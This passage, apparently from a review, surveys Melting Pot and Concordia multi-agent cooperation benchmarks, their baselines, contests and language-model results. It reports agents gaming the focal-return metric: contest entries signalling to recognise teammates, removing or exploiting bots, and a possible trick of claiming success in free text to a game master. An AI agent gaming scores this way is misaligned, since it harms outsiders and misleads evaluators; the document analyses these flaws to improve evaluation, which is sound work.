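These problems matter less when an agent faces many scenarios without knowing which one it is in. The two-player Prisoner's Dilemma in version 2.0 has ten scenarios. In some, the partner always cooperates or always defects, and constant defection scores highest. In others, the partner retaliates after one or two defections, copies the agent's last move, or defects until the agent punishes it, much like the partner in the first section's ten-round example. An agent that starts by cooperating, retaliates when necessary and then forgives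 should do reasonably well in nearly all of them. The average score across all ten is therefore better evidence of reciprocity than any single score, but it still depends on how many bots of each kind the designers included.

### What the first agents did

Leibo and colleagues tested three reinforcement learning methods: A3C, an established general method; V-MPO, then among the best on one-player tasks; and OPRE, designed for several agents. For each method, they trained a selfish version on the agent's own reward and a reward-sharing version on the group's average reward. Each agent trained for a billion steps. The table shows average rewards for the two V-MPO versions in the 2021 games.

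| Situation | Selfish | Reward-sharing | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean Up** | | | | |
| With training partners | 0.0 | 188.6 | – | 0.1 |
| Joining four altruists | 280.5 | 354.5 | 722.6 | 69.1 |
| Joined by three free riders | 0.0 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Commons Harvest: Open** | | | | |
| With training partners | 16.3 | 65.7 | – | 30.0 |
| Joined by two aggressive overharvesters | 16.2 | 24.5 | 16.1 | 10.1 |
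| **Commons Harvest: Closed** | | | | |
| With training partners | 99.4 | 26.1 | – | 0.3 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix** | | | | |
| With training partners | 7.3 | 18.6 | – | 0.9 |
| Joining seven cooperators | 21.3 | 6.0 | 55.7 | 1.9 |
| Joined by two defectors | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 0.5 |

In Clean Up, only the reward-sharing agents learned to keep the river clean. Selfish agents of all three kinds earned nothing with their training partners. They had still learned to eat apples, since selfish V-MPO agents earned four times as much as the random agent when altruists did the cleaning. The reward-sharing agents' cooperation was fragile, as their score fell from 188.6 to 13.5 when copies of one agent filled all seven places.

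Selfish agents overharvested so much in the open version of Commons Harvest that the random agent earned almost twice as much, presumably because it ate too slowly to strip the patches. But in the closed version, where a player can guard a room, selfish V-MPO agents earned nearly four times as much as reward-sharing ones. A selfish agent that controls a room gains by harvesting it sustainably.

Across the whole suite, the reward-sharing agents did worse than the selfish ones. Leibo and colleagues point out that a shared reward makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its actions helped, and that an agent can become "lazy" because it is also rewarded for the others' work. In some games they also blame overfitting, since agents that train only with cooperators learn only to cooperate, and defectors can then exploit them. The Stag Hunt results fit this explanation. Reward-sharing OPRE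 agents averaged 41.6 with their training partners but 2.4 when they joined a population of hare hunters, barely more than the random agent's 1.3. The selfish OPRE agents' average fell only from 29.5 to 26.4.

The Prisoner's Dilemma results fit less well. Reward-sharing agents earned far less than in training even when they joined seven unconditional cooperators, who were not trying to exploit them. Two of the game's rules may be responsible. Cooperators compete for the same green tokens, which Agapiou and colleagues say often run out in their version of the scenario. In the 2021 game, the player who earned less in an encounter also had to sit out for 200 steps, and after a tie, the player who had been shot sat out. An agent trained on the group's reward has little reason to care which player sits out, but as a visitor it is scored only on its own earnings.

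A high score with reciprocating bots doesn't prove that an agent reciprocates, either. In another Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, the bots cooperate until others have defected on them twice, then defect for the rest of the episode. The designers thought the best strategy was probably to cooperate until near the end. Selfish A3C agents scored 52.3 there, not far below the exploiter's 60.8, but their low scores with one another suggest that they mostly defected. An episode allows only about four rounds of encounters, so a defector may make most of its gains before the retaliation spreads.

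The exploiters often failed to provide an upper limit. In Clean Up with free riders, the exploiter earned nothing because it was selfish and the focal agents had to do all the cleaning. In some competitive games, the bots were too strong for an exploiter to learn against from scratch. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters trained on their group's reward might set a better limit in games that require cooperation.

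Strong teammates can also hide a lack of skill. None of the agents learned to cook in Collaborative Cooking, the suite's version of Overcooked, and all scored zero with their training partners. But in the kitchen where players can walk past one another, the random agent earned 247.8 when placed with three competent bots, and the exploiter earned 268.0. Most of that reward came from the bots' work, so the rescaled score is much more informative here than the raw one.

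### Melting Pot 2.0

The second version has more than twice as many substrates and more than three times as many scenarios as the first. The project's current page, Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot*, lists over 50 substrates and over 256 scenarios. According to Google DeepMind's *Releases*, the update replaced all the original substrates, bots and scenarios, so scores from 2021 can't be compared with later ones, even for games that kept their names. Researchers have since used four of the substrates in a public contest and adapted the protocol to games played in language.

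The main addition is roles, which let players in the same game have different abilities and information. In Daycare, a parent can pick fruit from trees and bushes but can't tell which kind the child likes. The child knows what it likes but can't reach the trees. If the child goes 200 steps without eating, it has a tantrum, and the parent earns nothing until that ends.

Other changes affect which strategies work well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, episodes no longer end at a known time, so an agent cannot plan to defect just before the end. After 1,000 steps, an episode has a 10% chance of ending after each further 100 steps. The protocol in the 2022 report describes only resident and visitor modes, and the project page no longer lists the universalisation test among its aims.

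Agapiou and colleagues repeated the experiments in 2022 with the same three methods, and the ranking changed. In 2021, V-MPO had come first, followed by OPRE and A3C. In 2022, A3C, renamed ACB, came first, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. The researchers attribute the change mainly to a component that rescales rewards during training, which only V-MPO had in 2021 but all three methods had in 2022. If they are right, the original ranking partly measured how well each method handled large and small rewards, which has little to do with social skill. They also say that they did not tune the methods carefully and that their results are not a definitive ranking.

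Reward-sharing agents again did worse overall but were the only ones to clearly beat the random agent in Clean Up. This time they were also among the best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where selfish agents had done better in most of the 2021 scenarios. The payoffs, rules and bots had all changed, so either result may depend as much on details of the test as on the agents.

The rescaled scores are still hard to interpret. In Coins, two players collect coins of two colours, and each player loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of their colour. The random agent did so badly that every trained agent looked successful by comparison, but the researchers watched them play and found that none had learned to cooperate. In one set of cooking scenarios, the random agent scored highest because it stayed out of the bots' way.

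### Faster versions and newer methods

*SocialJax* reports that training on Melting Pot requires over 1,000 processors and that the code for the original baselines is not public. Guo and colleagues therefore rebuilt nine games, most of them from Melting Pot 2.0, to run on graphics chips. On a machine with 14 processors and one graphics chip, training is at least 50 times faster than with Melting Pot's example code.

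*SocialJax* also counts cooperative acts directly, such as how much of the river the agents clean or how many apples they leave. This helps separate agents that cooperate from agents that benefit when others do. It adds faster games, training methods and measures of behaviour, but no new collection of unfamiliar players. A good result in training shows that a group of agents has solved the dilemma among themselves, while Melting Pot's scenarios were built to test how agents behave with players they haven't met.

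One training method in *SocialJax* mixes an agent's own reward with the average reward of the others, much like the weighted payoff in the first section. Changing the mix produces agents anywhere between selfish and reward-sharing, and an intermediate mix could avoid the worst results of both extremes. But Leibo and colleagues concluded that a good agent must be selfish or generous depending on the situation, and an agent trained with a fixed mix doesn't learn from it when to be selfish and when to be generous.

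Later papers often use Melting Pot games to compare training methods. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) reports Clean Up scores of 100% for its own method, and 86.2% for MAPPO and 0% for COMA, two standard methods. In the two other games shown, the best method also scores exactly 100% and COMA exactly 0%. Rescaling scores between the worst and best methods would produce this pattern, so 100% probably doesn't mean that the method has solved Clean Up.

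*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) stays closer to Melting Pot's original purpose by testing agents with three official bots that were absent from their training. They play Coop Mining, where a player can mine iron alone for 1 point or gold with one partner for 8 points each. The paper's method, which predicts what a partner intends to do, did best. But the researchers reduced the game to two players, which removes the problem of finding a willing partner in a group.

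### Language models in Clean Up and Commons Harvest

Language models can play these games without first training in the substrate if a scaffold describes the scene in text. Some researchers do train them, as in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), which uses small models in both games. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, in versions of the two games with hidden rules.

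In OpenCleanup, a player makes a cleaning tool by picking up two parts in a particular order. Of the 16 possible pairs, seven clean some type of waste and nine do nothing, which allows more than 57 million sets of rules. In OpenHarvest, an apple's colour and ripeness determine its value and how fast it grows back. Five copies of the same model play five trials of up to 400 steps under one set of rules. They can't talk to one another, but each keeps notes between trials. Because there are so many possible rules, descriptions of the original games in a model's training data give it little advantage.

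Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both OpenCleanup and OpenHarvest. In OpenCleanup, its reward jumped after the first trial and stayed high, whereas several other models improved in the second trial and then declined. Learning the rules did not reliably lead to cooperation, and fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on. In OpenHarvest, every model beat a simple program that eats apples as fast as it can, but only Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol did so clearly. Every team eventually ate all the apples, including Opus 5.5's, even though that model described the dilemma in its own notes.

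Apples left at the end of a trial are worthless, so whether eating the last ones is a mistake depends on how early they run out. Guo and colleagues also used only three sets of rules per game, and a team that could talk might have agreed on limits. Each team consisted of copies of one model, so these results are closer to self-play than to Melting Pot's tests with unfamiliar co-players.

The researchers also put five different models in one group. In OpenCleanup, a single cooperative agent kept the apples growing for everyone but earned less itself as a result. In OpenHarvest, one such agent could not save the apples, because the others could eat whatever it left. Melting Pot's main measure, if applied to each agent in the OpenCleanup group separately, could rank the cleaning agent below those that relied on it.

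## The 2023 Melting Pot contest

In 2023, researchers from the Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind ran a public contest using four mixed-motive Melting Pot games. The winning entry was a set of hand-written rules that let its agents recognise one another and treat everyone else as a rival. The organisers later found that many high-ranking entries had earned their scores partly at the expense of unfamiliar players.

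### Four games and a hidden test

| Game | Players | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 7 | Eat apples that grow only if someone cleans the river |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Collect "cooperate" or "defect" tokens, then confront one another |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Plant and eat berries, which ripen faster if most are the same colour, although players disagree about which colour they like |
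| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Claim walls by colouring them, starting from separate rooms, with the option of breaking in and removing other players for good |

Entrants submitted a group of agents for each game, and the organisers tested them with bots in both resident and visitor mode. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*, the announcement, presented these as settings where agents must cooperate to earn a high per-capita return. The contest had three phases:

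| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best earlier baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice generalisation | 12 hidden | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final evaluation | 51 hidden | 80 (20 for some weak entries) | 23 | 8 |

Entrants had already received feedback on almost a quarter of the hidden final test before it began. In the second phase, teams could revise their agents for ten days and see how each new version scored on 12 scenarios, though not which bots it had met. Trivedi and colleagues report that they drew those 12 scenarios from the 51 used in the final test. Each team then chose up to three of its existing entries, and only the best one counted.

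The organisers ranked entries by focal per-capita return, rescaled so that, in each scenario, the worst agent from the Melting Pot 2.0 experiments scored 0 and the best scored 1. According to AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest, the organisers averaged these scores within each game and then across the four games. AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update* indicates that the best earlier agent was usually the exploiter, which had trained with the scenario's own bots. Eight teams averaged more than 1 without that advantage, so they were clearly good at earning reward.

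### The winning rules

Team Marlshmallows won with a different program for each game, none of which learned from experience. The programs navigated with breadth-first search, which finds the shortest route by checking every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the rules in detail.

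In Territory: Rooms, the agents begin with a fixed routine of turning and firing a beam that claims walls. Any neighbour who doesn't do the same must be a bot. Agents that first see each other later identify themselves by firing the beam, and since each has only eight others to greet, a player who fires it more than eight times must also be a bot. The agents take unclaimed walls and walls that bots have claimed, and from step 70 they break into other rooms to find more. If they can reach a bot, they try to shoot it, using the delay before it can fire again.

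In Clean Up, the agents go to the west wall and line up. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others in the line eat apples for the rest of the episode. One cleaner leaves for the orchard if it has seen at least two other players in the water during the last 20 steps, and the other leaves if it has seen at least three. Either cleaner also leaves after 20 steps without seeing any dirt. A cleaner in the orchard goes back to cleaning after three steps without seeing any apples. The group therefore cleans if necessary but stops when enough other players are doing it.

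The other two programs are simpler. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents eat the nearest ripe berry, turn other berries red when none is ripe, and shoot green players who come within range. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they pick up "defect" tokens whenever they can see any, and confront the nearest available player once they have two tokens of either kind. This program does not recognise teammates, so the agents usually defect against one another as well as against the bots.

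The line-up and the beam signal are private conventions, like the ones Hanabi agents learn in self-play. Such conventions hurt Hanabi agents when they play with strangers, because players need to understand each other to score, but in the contest they help agents recognize outsiders, who fail to follow them.

Trivedi and colleagues say the winner succeeded because people could easily understand the games' rules, so the developers could watch their program play, find a weakness and fix it. They suggest that more complicated games might have favoured learning. However, writing such programs no longer requires much human work. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write and revise Python programs for versions of Clean Up and Gathering, and these programs easily beat a simple reinforcement learning method. They could see the entire game and played only with copies of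 themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how they would play with unfamiliar partners.

### How the learned entries compared

The other leading entries used a mixture of learning and hand-written rules. Their approaches to the Prisoner's Dilemma show how much they differed:

| Team | Method | Approach to the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Marlshmallows | Hand-written rules | Prefer "defect" tokens and confront the nearest player |
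| monkey_king | Hand-written rules | Seek cooperation, then switch to defection after repeated defections by others |
| Tess-v1 | Reinforcement learning | Train with a bonus of 30 for cooperating in an encounter and a penalty of 1 for taking a "defect" token |
| MeltingTeam | Reinforcement learning | Train with a reward of 3 for mutual cooperation and nothing for any other outcome |
| rookie | Reinforcement learning with added rules | Make each agent a permanent cooperator or defector, and stop defectors from starting encounters |

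Hand-written rules can be cooperative, as monkey_king's program shows. The teams that used learning still designed rewards by hand for each game, often to produce a behaviour they had already chosen. In Clean Up, Tess-v1 rewarded agents for recent cleaning whenever any player ate an apple, so that they could learn that cleaning was useful. In Territory: Rooms, the same team gave agents a larger reward for killing another player than for capturing a wall.

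Some learning teams also wanted to favour their own agents. MeltingTeam thought it would be ideal in the Prisoner's Dilemma to cooperate with its own agents and defect against the bots. It settled for cooperating with everyone because its agents couldn't easily distinguish the two in the images they received. Team rookie had its agents colour only the middle of their walls at the start of Territory: Rooms so that they could recognise each other. It planned a similar signal for Allelopathic Harvest, where its agents would turn blue, an unpopular colour, but it confused the codes for red and blue and discovered the mistake on the last day.

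Favouring one's own group was therefore an obvious response to the scoring rule, whatever method a team used. The hand-written entries favoured their own group more effectively because their developers could program a recognition signal directly.

### Gains at outsiders' expense

Trivedi and colleagues compared the focal agents' returns with those of the bots in the same games. Teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns, and this problem was particularly severe for hand-written entries. In one recorded episode of a territory game, two focal agents killed the only bot and then shared the territory.

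An example with invented numbers shows why the ranking rewarded this. Suppose that two focal agents and one bot can either share a territory or fight over it:

| Outcome (invented numbers) | Agent A | Agent B | Bot | Focal average | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents remove the bot | 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 60 |
| All three share | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The contest would rank the first outcome higher, by 90 to 70, even though the three players earn 30 points less in total. The organisers' definition of cooperative intelligence includes promoting social welfare, the sum of everyone's rewards, but an agent could score well without raising that sum.

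Averaging over all the players would fix this example but not every similar one. If the agents earned 110 each by removing the bot, the average of all three would be about 73, which is still more than 70. Trivedi and colleagues mention two other welfare measures that would both be zero if the bot earned nothing: Rawlsian welfare, which counts only the worst-off player's reward, and Nash welfare, which multiplies the players' rewards together.

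A low return for the bots does not always indicate bad behaviour, though. In one public scenario of Territory: Rooms, the visiting bot is an aggressor, so removing it could be self-defence. In another, the bot does nothing, and removing it is plainly exploitation. In Clean Up, a group that leaves fewer apples for free riders also lowers the bots' return. The comparison is most informative when researchers know what kind of bot was present.

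The appendix describes a milder case in Clean Up, where the bots start cleaning if a focal agent does. The focal agents line up to recognise one another, get the bots to clean the river, and then eat apples full-time while the bots keep it clean. The organisers do not consider this outcome necessarily antisocial, but such bots were built to test reciprocity, and the focal agents show little of it.

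High-ranking teams were also inconsistent. The top two did very well in a few games and badly in others, which an average can hide because scores can go far above 1. In an invented example, a team that scores 2, 2, 0.3 and 0.3 in the four games averages 1.15 and beats a team that scores 1.1 in all of them. The teams' confidence intervals barely overlapped, so chance does not explain the final order. The order stayed the same when the organisers dropped the best and worst quarter of episodes, but the gaps between teams became much smaller.

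### Capability profiles

An average score does not show where a team did well or poorly, so the organisers tagged each scenario with the demands it makes on an agent, such as reciprocity or convention following. They then used a statistical model called a measurement layout to infer each entry's abilities from its scores. If an entry's scores drop whenever a demand is present, the model infers that the entry lacks the corresponding ability.

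The first version, in the contest report, used eight features: the four games, resident and visitor mode, and the need for defence or flexibility. Of the eight entries examined, the winner had the lowest ability in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although it looked strong as a visitor, in defence and in flexibility. A low-ranking team was the best of the eight in Allelopathic Harvest. On results not used to fit the model, predictions from the profiles had roughly half the squared error of predictions from each entry's average. A black-box prediction program roughly halved the error again, but it does not produce an ability profile.

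Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, built a second version that focuses on social abilities. They began with 16 yes-or-no tags, removed duplicates, and kept the seven that went with lower scores: reciprocity, convention following, forgiveness, teaching, time pressure, visiting, and a tag called "prosocial newcomers". For each entry, the model estimates a number between 0 and 1 for each of the seven abilities, and one more, the base chance, that stands in for any demand a scenario doesn't make. The predicted score is the product of seven factors:

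predicted score = product over the seven demands of (the ability, if the scenario makes that demand; the base chance, if it doesn't)

The scores here are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table shows the formula's results for one of the winning team's entries and one from a lower-ranked team. It covers two scenarios, one that makes none of the demands and one that requires only reciprocity.

| Entry | Base chance | Reciprocity | Predicted score, no demands | Predicted score, reciprocity only |
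|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 0.837 | 0.416 | 0.837⁷ = 0.29 | 0.416 × 0.837⁶ = 0.14 |
| Lower-ranked team | 0.811 | 0.820 | 0.811⁷ = 0.23 | 0.820 × 0.811⁶ = 0.23 |

The winning entry does better than the other entry in scenarios without social demands, but its predicted score halves when reciprocity matters. The other entry does equally well in both kinds of scenario. A single ranking would show only that the winning entry scored higher overall.

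Tešić and colleagues found this pattern more widely. Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocating and following conventions. The researchers think the leading teams, including some that used learning, may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought no extra benefit.

The abilities may not match their names. The winning entry's "visitor" ability was 0.974, close to the maximum, but the public visitor scenarios include groups of unconditional cooperators and groups that do nothing. An agent can do well with these groups by taking advantage of them, without learning any local customs. The reciprocity estimate may also partly reflect performance in particular games, because the public scenarios with reciprocating bots are all in Clean Up or the Prisoner's Dilemma, and this version of the model doesn't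 account for which game an entry is playing. An entry that is bad at the Prisoner's Dilemma for any reason could therefore appear to lack reciprocity.

Some tags also appear in only a few scenarios, so the estimates for those tags are imprecise. For several entries, the tags predicted scores poorly, and Tešić and colleagues left those entries out of their comparison of profiles. They recommend that future contests use tags that overlap less and occur more often.

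### The organisers' lessons

Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons from the contest:

1. Hand-written policies overfitted to the focal agents' reward more than learned ones did. The organisers had assumed that reinforcement learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, and had not planned for people who would do so deliberately.
2. Ranking teams game by game would have stopped them from winning through success in only a few games. The final scenarios may also have been too similar to the public ones, so future tests should be more varied.
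3. Several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial behaviour better than one.

Banning hand-written rules, as the first lesson might suggest, would leave in place the incentive, which the learning teams had also noticed. The third lesson addresses that incentive. Gallego's experiment suggests that extra metrics can also help developers improve their agents. In Clean Up, a poor total reward could mean that too few players are cleaning or that too many are. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was also given figures for equality, sustainability and peace, its programs earned the group an average of 2.75 points per step, compared with 1.79 when it was given only the reward.

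The organisers still consider the contest a success. It attracted more than 600 participants in over 100 teams, some of them new to the field, and offered up to $50,000 of computing credits to groups that were underrepresented or lacked computing power. Several entries, including some trained by reinforcement learning, beat the published baselines on the same scenarios. The organisers regard this as progress on cooperation with unfamiliar players, but the scores are limited evidence of that. Entries and baselines are both measured by focal return, which an entry can raise by cooperating better or by exploiting the bots more effectively.

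Trivedi and colleagues make a stronger case about what the contest revealed about the test. The earlier Melting Pot experiments had used only reinforcement learning agents, which had no built-in way to recognise their own side. Entrants competing for prize money were the first to show how much an agent could gain by doing so. Trivedi and colleagues call Melting Pot an unsolved problem, with plenty of room for better scores in the vast majority of scenarios, and propose the bots' return as a secondary measure for future work. Many of the same organisers later ran the Concordia contest for language models. Smith and colleagues report that several participants in that contest found their agents scored much higher in development than in the final test.

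## The Concordia contest and cooperation in language

In the 2024 Concordia contest, language models had to haggle, organise strikes and negotiate alliances in ordinary English. All five settings were mixed-motive games. Entrants wrote scaffolds for one small language model, and the organisers tested the scaffolds in situations and with partners that the entrants had not seen. Only five of the 25 entries clearly beat a preset agent. The results are better evidence of which scaffolds helped that model than of how well language models can cooperate.

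### How Concordia runs a scene

The contest ran on Concordia, a software library for simulating social situations. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes its design, which comes from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons and Dragons. In these games, players say what their characters try to do and a game master decides what happens. In Concordia, language models play both the characters and the game master.

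When a character attempts something, the game master does four things:

1. It works out the current state of the world from its memory of past events and from tracked quantities such as money or votes.
2. It writes a sentence describing what happened as a result of the attempt. If Alice tries to buy groceries, the event might be that she met Bob in the cereal aisle.
3. It decides which characters noticed, and writes an observation for each of them.
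4. It updates the tracked quantities. It can also reject an impossible action, such as paying more money than the character has.

Each character has a memory of everything it has observed, which is usually too long to fit in a prompt. The scaffold therefore contains components that each look up relevant memories and summarise one topic, such as the character's goals or finances. It then asks the model what the character does next:

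*a* ~ *p*( · | *f*(*z*₁, …, *zₙ*))

Here *z*₁ to *zₙ* are the summaries, *f* combines them into one prompt, and *p* gives the probability of each possible reply. The action *a* is a random sample from those replies. The game master's events are random samples too, so the same scaffold can get different results in the same scenario.

Designers can limit what the game master makes up by writing some of its rules in ordinary code and leaving the rest to a language model (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*). Someone writing a story may want a game master that improvises, but a fair test needs consistent rules and a clear measure of success.

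### The five settings

Smith and colleagues labelled each setting with the abilities they expected it to demand:

| Setting | What the characters do | Expected demands |
|---|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Choose a pub to visit with friends who have different favourites, when some pubs may close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Negotiate fruit prices over several rounds | Negotiation, calculation |
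| Labor Collective Action | Decide each day whether to strike for higher pay or keep working | Persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages against raiders, and win the support of influential villagers | Negotiation, persuasion |
| Reality Show | Play the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt as contestants, with time to talk before each decision | Persuasion, calculation, convention following, discouraging antisocial behaviour |

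In the 2023 Concordia paper, Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that asking a language model to play the Prisoner's Dilemma is not a valid test, because the model was trained on many papers about it. Many researchers think putting the same incentives in a new story, as the contest does, reduces this problem. The organisers also varied the time, the place and the number of characters, and gave each character a life history and personality that entrants did not know in advance.

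CBMM's *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), an announcement from a research centre at MIT, describes the task as building agents that can role-play as people who need to cooperate. A model playing a stubborn character might refuse a good deal to stay in character, which would lower its score even if it understood the deal.

### One round of the labour dispute

Smith and colleagues describe the labour dispute without giving its payoffs, so the numbers in this example are invented. Five workers earn 2 coins a day for three days. Anyone who strikes on the first day earns nothing that day, and everyone works on the other two. If at least four strike, the boss raises the wage to 5 coins from the second day. Nora, one of the workers, is the agent under test.

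1. The game master tells Nora that the boss has cut wages and that a labour organiser wants a strike.
2. Nora's scaffold stores this and summarises her situation, her character and what the others seem likely to do.
3. Nora talks to the other workers, and the game master tells each of them what they hear.
4. Nora decides to strike or to work.
5. The game master counts the strikers, updates everyone's money and wages, and describes the result to the workers.
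6. After the last day, a language model acting as scorer turns the outcome into points for Nora, and the organisers rescale them.

These are Nora's total earnings in coins:

| Other workers who strike | Nora works | Nora strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 |

Nora gains by striking only if exactly three others strike. She can gain more by talking than by striking, because if she persuades enough hesitant workers to join, she earns at least 10 coins instead of 6.

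The contest rescaled each agent's individual return between the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in the scenario. If the points equal the coins, Nora scores (10 − 4) / (12 − 4) = 0.75 if she joins a successful strike and 1 if she works while the other four strike. In their general protocol, Smith and colleagues propose a different measure, the share of players who cooperate. It would reverse the order, giving 100% if she joins and 80% if she doesn't. Smith and colleagues say that defecting typically lowered an agent's own reward, so the real payoffs may not have favored defection in most scenarios.

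### The game master's influence on scores

Nora's score also depends on the game master. If she makes a good case for striking but the game master decides that a hesitant worker didn't hear it, the strike may fail. An agent can also get undeserved credit if players describe their actions in free text, as they could in the contest. If it writes "Nora wins over the whole workforce", the game master might accept this even though no worker was persuaded. The game master's judgment matters less if players simply choose to strike or work and ordinary code counts the strikers.

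Later Concordia users have tightened this part of the system. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), a study of theory of mind, agents choose from a list of actions, and an extra component determines whether and how each action affects anyone else. The United Nations University released a Concordia tool in *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026) and published the exact version it used for its results, including two small patches to the game master.

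Smith and colleagues did not measure how much the game master affected the contest scores. One way to measure this would be to replay the same recorded actions many times and see how much the score changes. The 2023 Concordia paper also recommends varying the wording of prompts, because language models are often sensitive to it.

### One model for every entry

From September to November 2024, entrants could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, 197 people took part and made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered the final evaluation. The organisers tested those entries in 14 hidden scenarios, in both resident and visitor mode. The background characters included naive altruists, stubborn players and conditional cooperators. Some scenarios had uncooperative groups, to test whether agents could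 recognise when cooperating would gain them nothing. The best five entries then played against one another, with the preset agent as a sixth player.

Every entry used Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter Google model from 2024, and had the same limits on how often it could call the model and how much text it could use. Differences in performance between entries therefore had to come from their scaffolds or from chance.

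However, the ranking may hold only for that model. In Hanabi, the Sherlock scaffold lowered the scores of most non-reasoning models, while the strongest models did well with it. Similarly, a scaffold that makes Gemma 2 list everyone's goals before acting might help it considerably but add nothing to a 2026 model that already does this unprompted.

Many failures in the contest were also basic. Entrants reported that characters said one thing and did another, and the model sometimes produced text unrelated to the task. Gemma 2 seems to have run the game master as well, since Smith and colleagues list access to it as the only computing requirement for repeating their results. A low score could therefore come from a bad decision by the agent or from a confused description of the scene. Neither is much evidence about the far stronger models of late 2026.

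### Scores and the "rational agent"

The average score was 0.426 on the scale from 0 to 1, but averages varied widely between scenarios and came close to 0.9 in one. The theoretical maximum may require unusually helpful partners, like the four strikers who let Nora earn 12 coins, and no agent can reach it if the background characters refuse to help. An average of 0.426 therefore does not mean that agents took 43% of their opportunities to cooperate.

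The preset agent, called "rational agent", is a more useful comparison. Despite its name, it was one of the organisers' ready-made scaffolds rather than an ideal player, and it finished 16th out of 26 in the main ranking. Smith and colleagues do not explain how it makes decisions. The Cooperative AI Foundation counted 15 entries that did better than its best preset agent. Using a statistical model that accounts for differences in scenario difficulty, Smith and colleagues found that only five were clearly better. The other leads were too small to rule out chance.

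The main ranking used Elo ratings, which come from chess and are based on wins and losses between pairs of players. On the usual Elo scale, if A and B have ratings *R_A* and *R_B*, then

expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R_B* − *R_A*)/400))

These were the ratings of the six finalists:

| Agent | How it decides | Hidden scenarios | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal (winner) | Looks for common ground while keeping its own expected profit in mind | 1564 | 1561 |
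| fluffyagent | Works out the situation and the other players, then asks the model to reason as a trusted adviser | 1577 | 1538 |
| Loss-aversion agent | Rates the possible loss from each action from 0 to 10 and picks the lowest | 1562 | 1533 |
| super_agent | Considers each player's state of mind and avoids risk | 1566 | 1476 |
| Rational agent | Preset by the organisers | 1477 | 1459 |
| MegaMind | Chooses among several "expert" personalities to counter the other players | 1588 | 1433 |

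The five entries were nearly tied after the hidden scenarios. MegaMind led the eventual winner by 24 rating points, which corresponds to an expected score of only 53%. In the final, MegaMind fell from first place to last. It may have handled the organisers' characters better than it handled the other teams' agents, but the published ratings have no margins of error, so part of the fall could be chance.

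Because Elo ratings can be unstable when differences are small, Smith and colleagues also ranked the agents by several other methods. Copeland's method counts how many rivals an agent beats head-to-head. Ranked Pairs accepts the clearest head-to-head wins first and ignores later ones that contradict them. Iterative Maximal Lotteries finds the agent, or mix of agents, that no rival beats on average, removes it and repeats. In the final, all three methods agreed with Elo on the top three agents, but they put MegaMind fourth. They agreed less on the hidden scenarios, where the winner came joint second by Copeland's method, eighth by Ranked Pairs and 13th by an experimental method that treats every run separately. Its victory is therefore good evidence that it played well with the other finalists, but weaker evidence that it was the best with unfamiliar partners in general.

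The strategy of recognising one's own side won the Melting Pot contest but did not help much here. Secret AIgent, which tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them, finished 20th by Elo. Sherlock, which looked for potential "colluders" and changed its strategy if it found any, finished 23rd. An agent placed alone among the organisers' characters has no copies to find, and a small model may struggle to recognise copies from conversation alone.

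Explicit theory of mind did not guarantee success either. Two finalists reasoned explicitly about other players' minds, but another entry built around the same idea, Synthetic ToM, finished tenth. Cross, Haber and Yamins found that language-model agents needed both explicit theory of mind and individual personas to reproduce human behaviour in social dilemmas, but that is a different goal from earning a high return.

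Programming skill may have mattered more than knowledge of game theory. Among entrants who answered a survey, a better final rank correlated strongly with self-reported skill in programming (0.81) and in working with open-source code (0.95). Those who rated themselves highly in game theory tended to rank slightly worse. At most 20 teams answered, so these correlations are only suggestive.

### Were the low scores due to cooperation?

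Smith and colleagues labelled the scenarios by the abilities they called for before seeing any entries, so they couldn't have picked the labels to fit the results. The labels for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, convention following and discouraging antisocial behaviour each went with a drop in scores of 10 to 20 percentage points, which they consider the expected result if the test measures the intended abilities.

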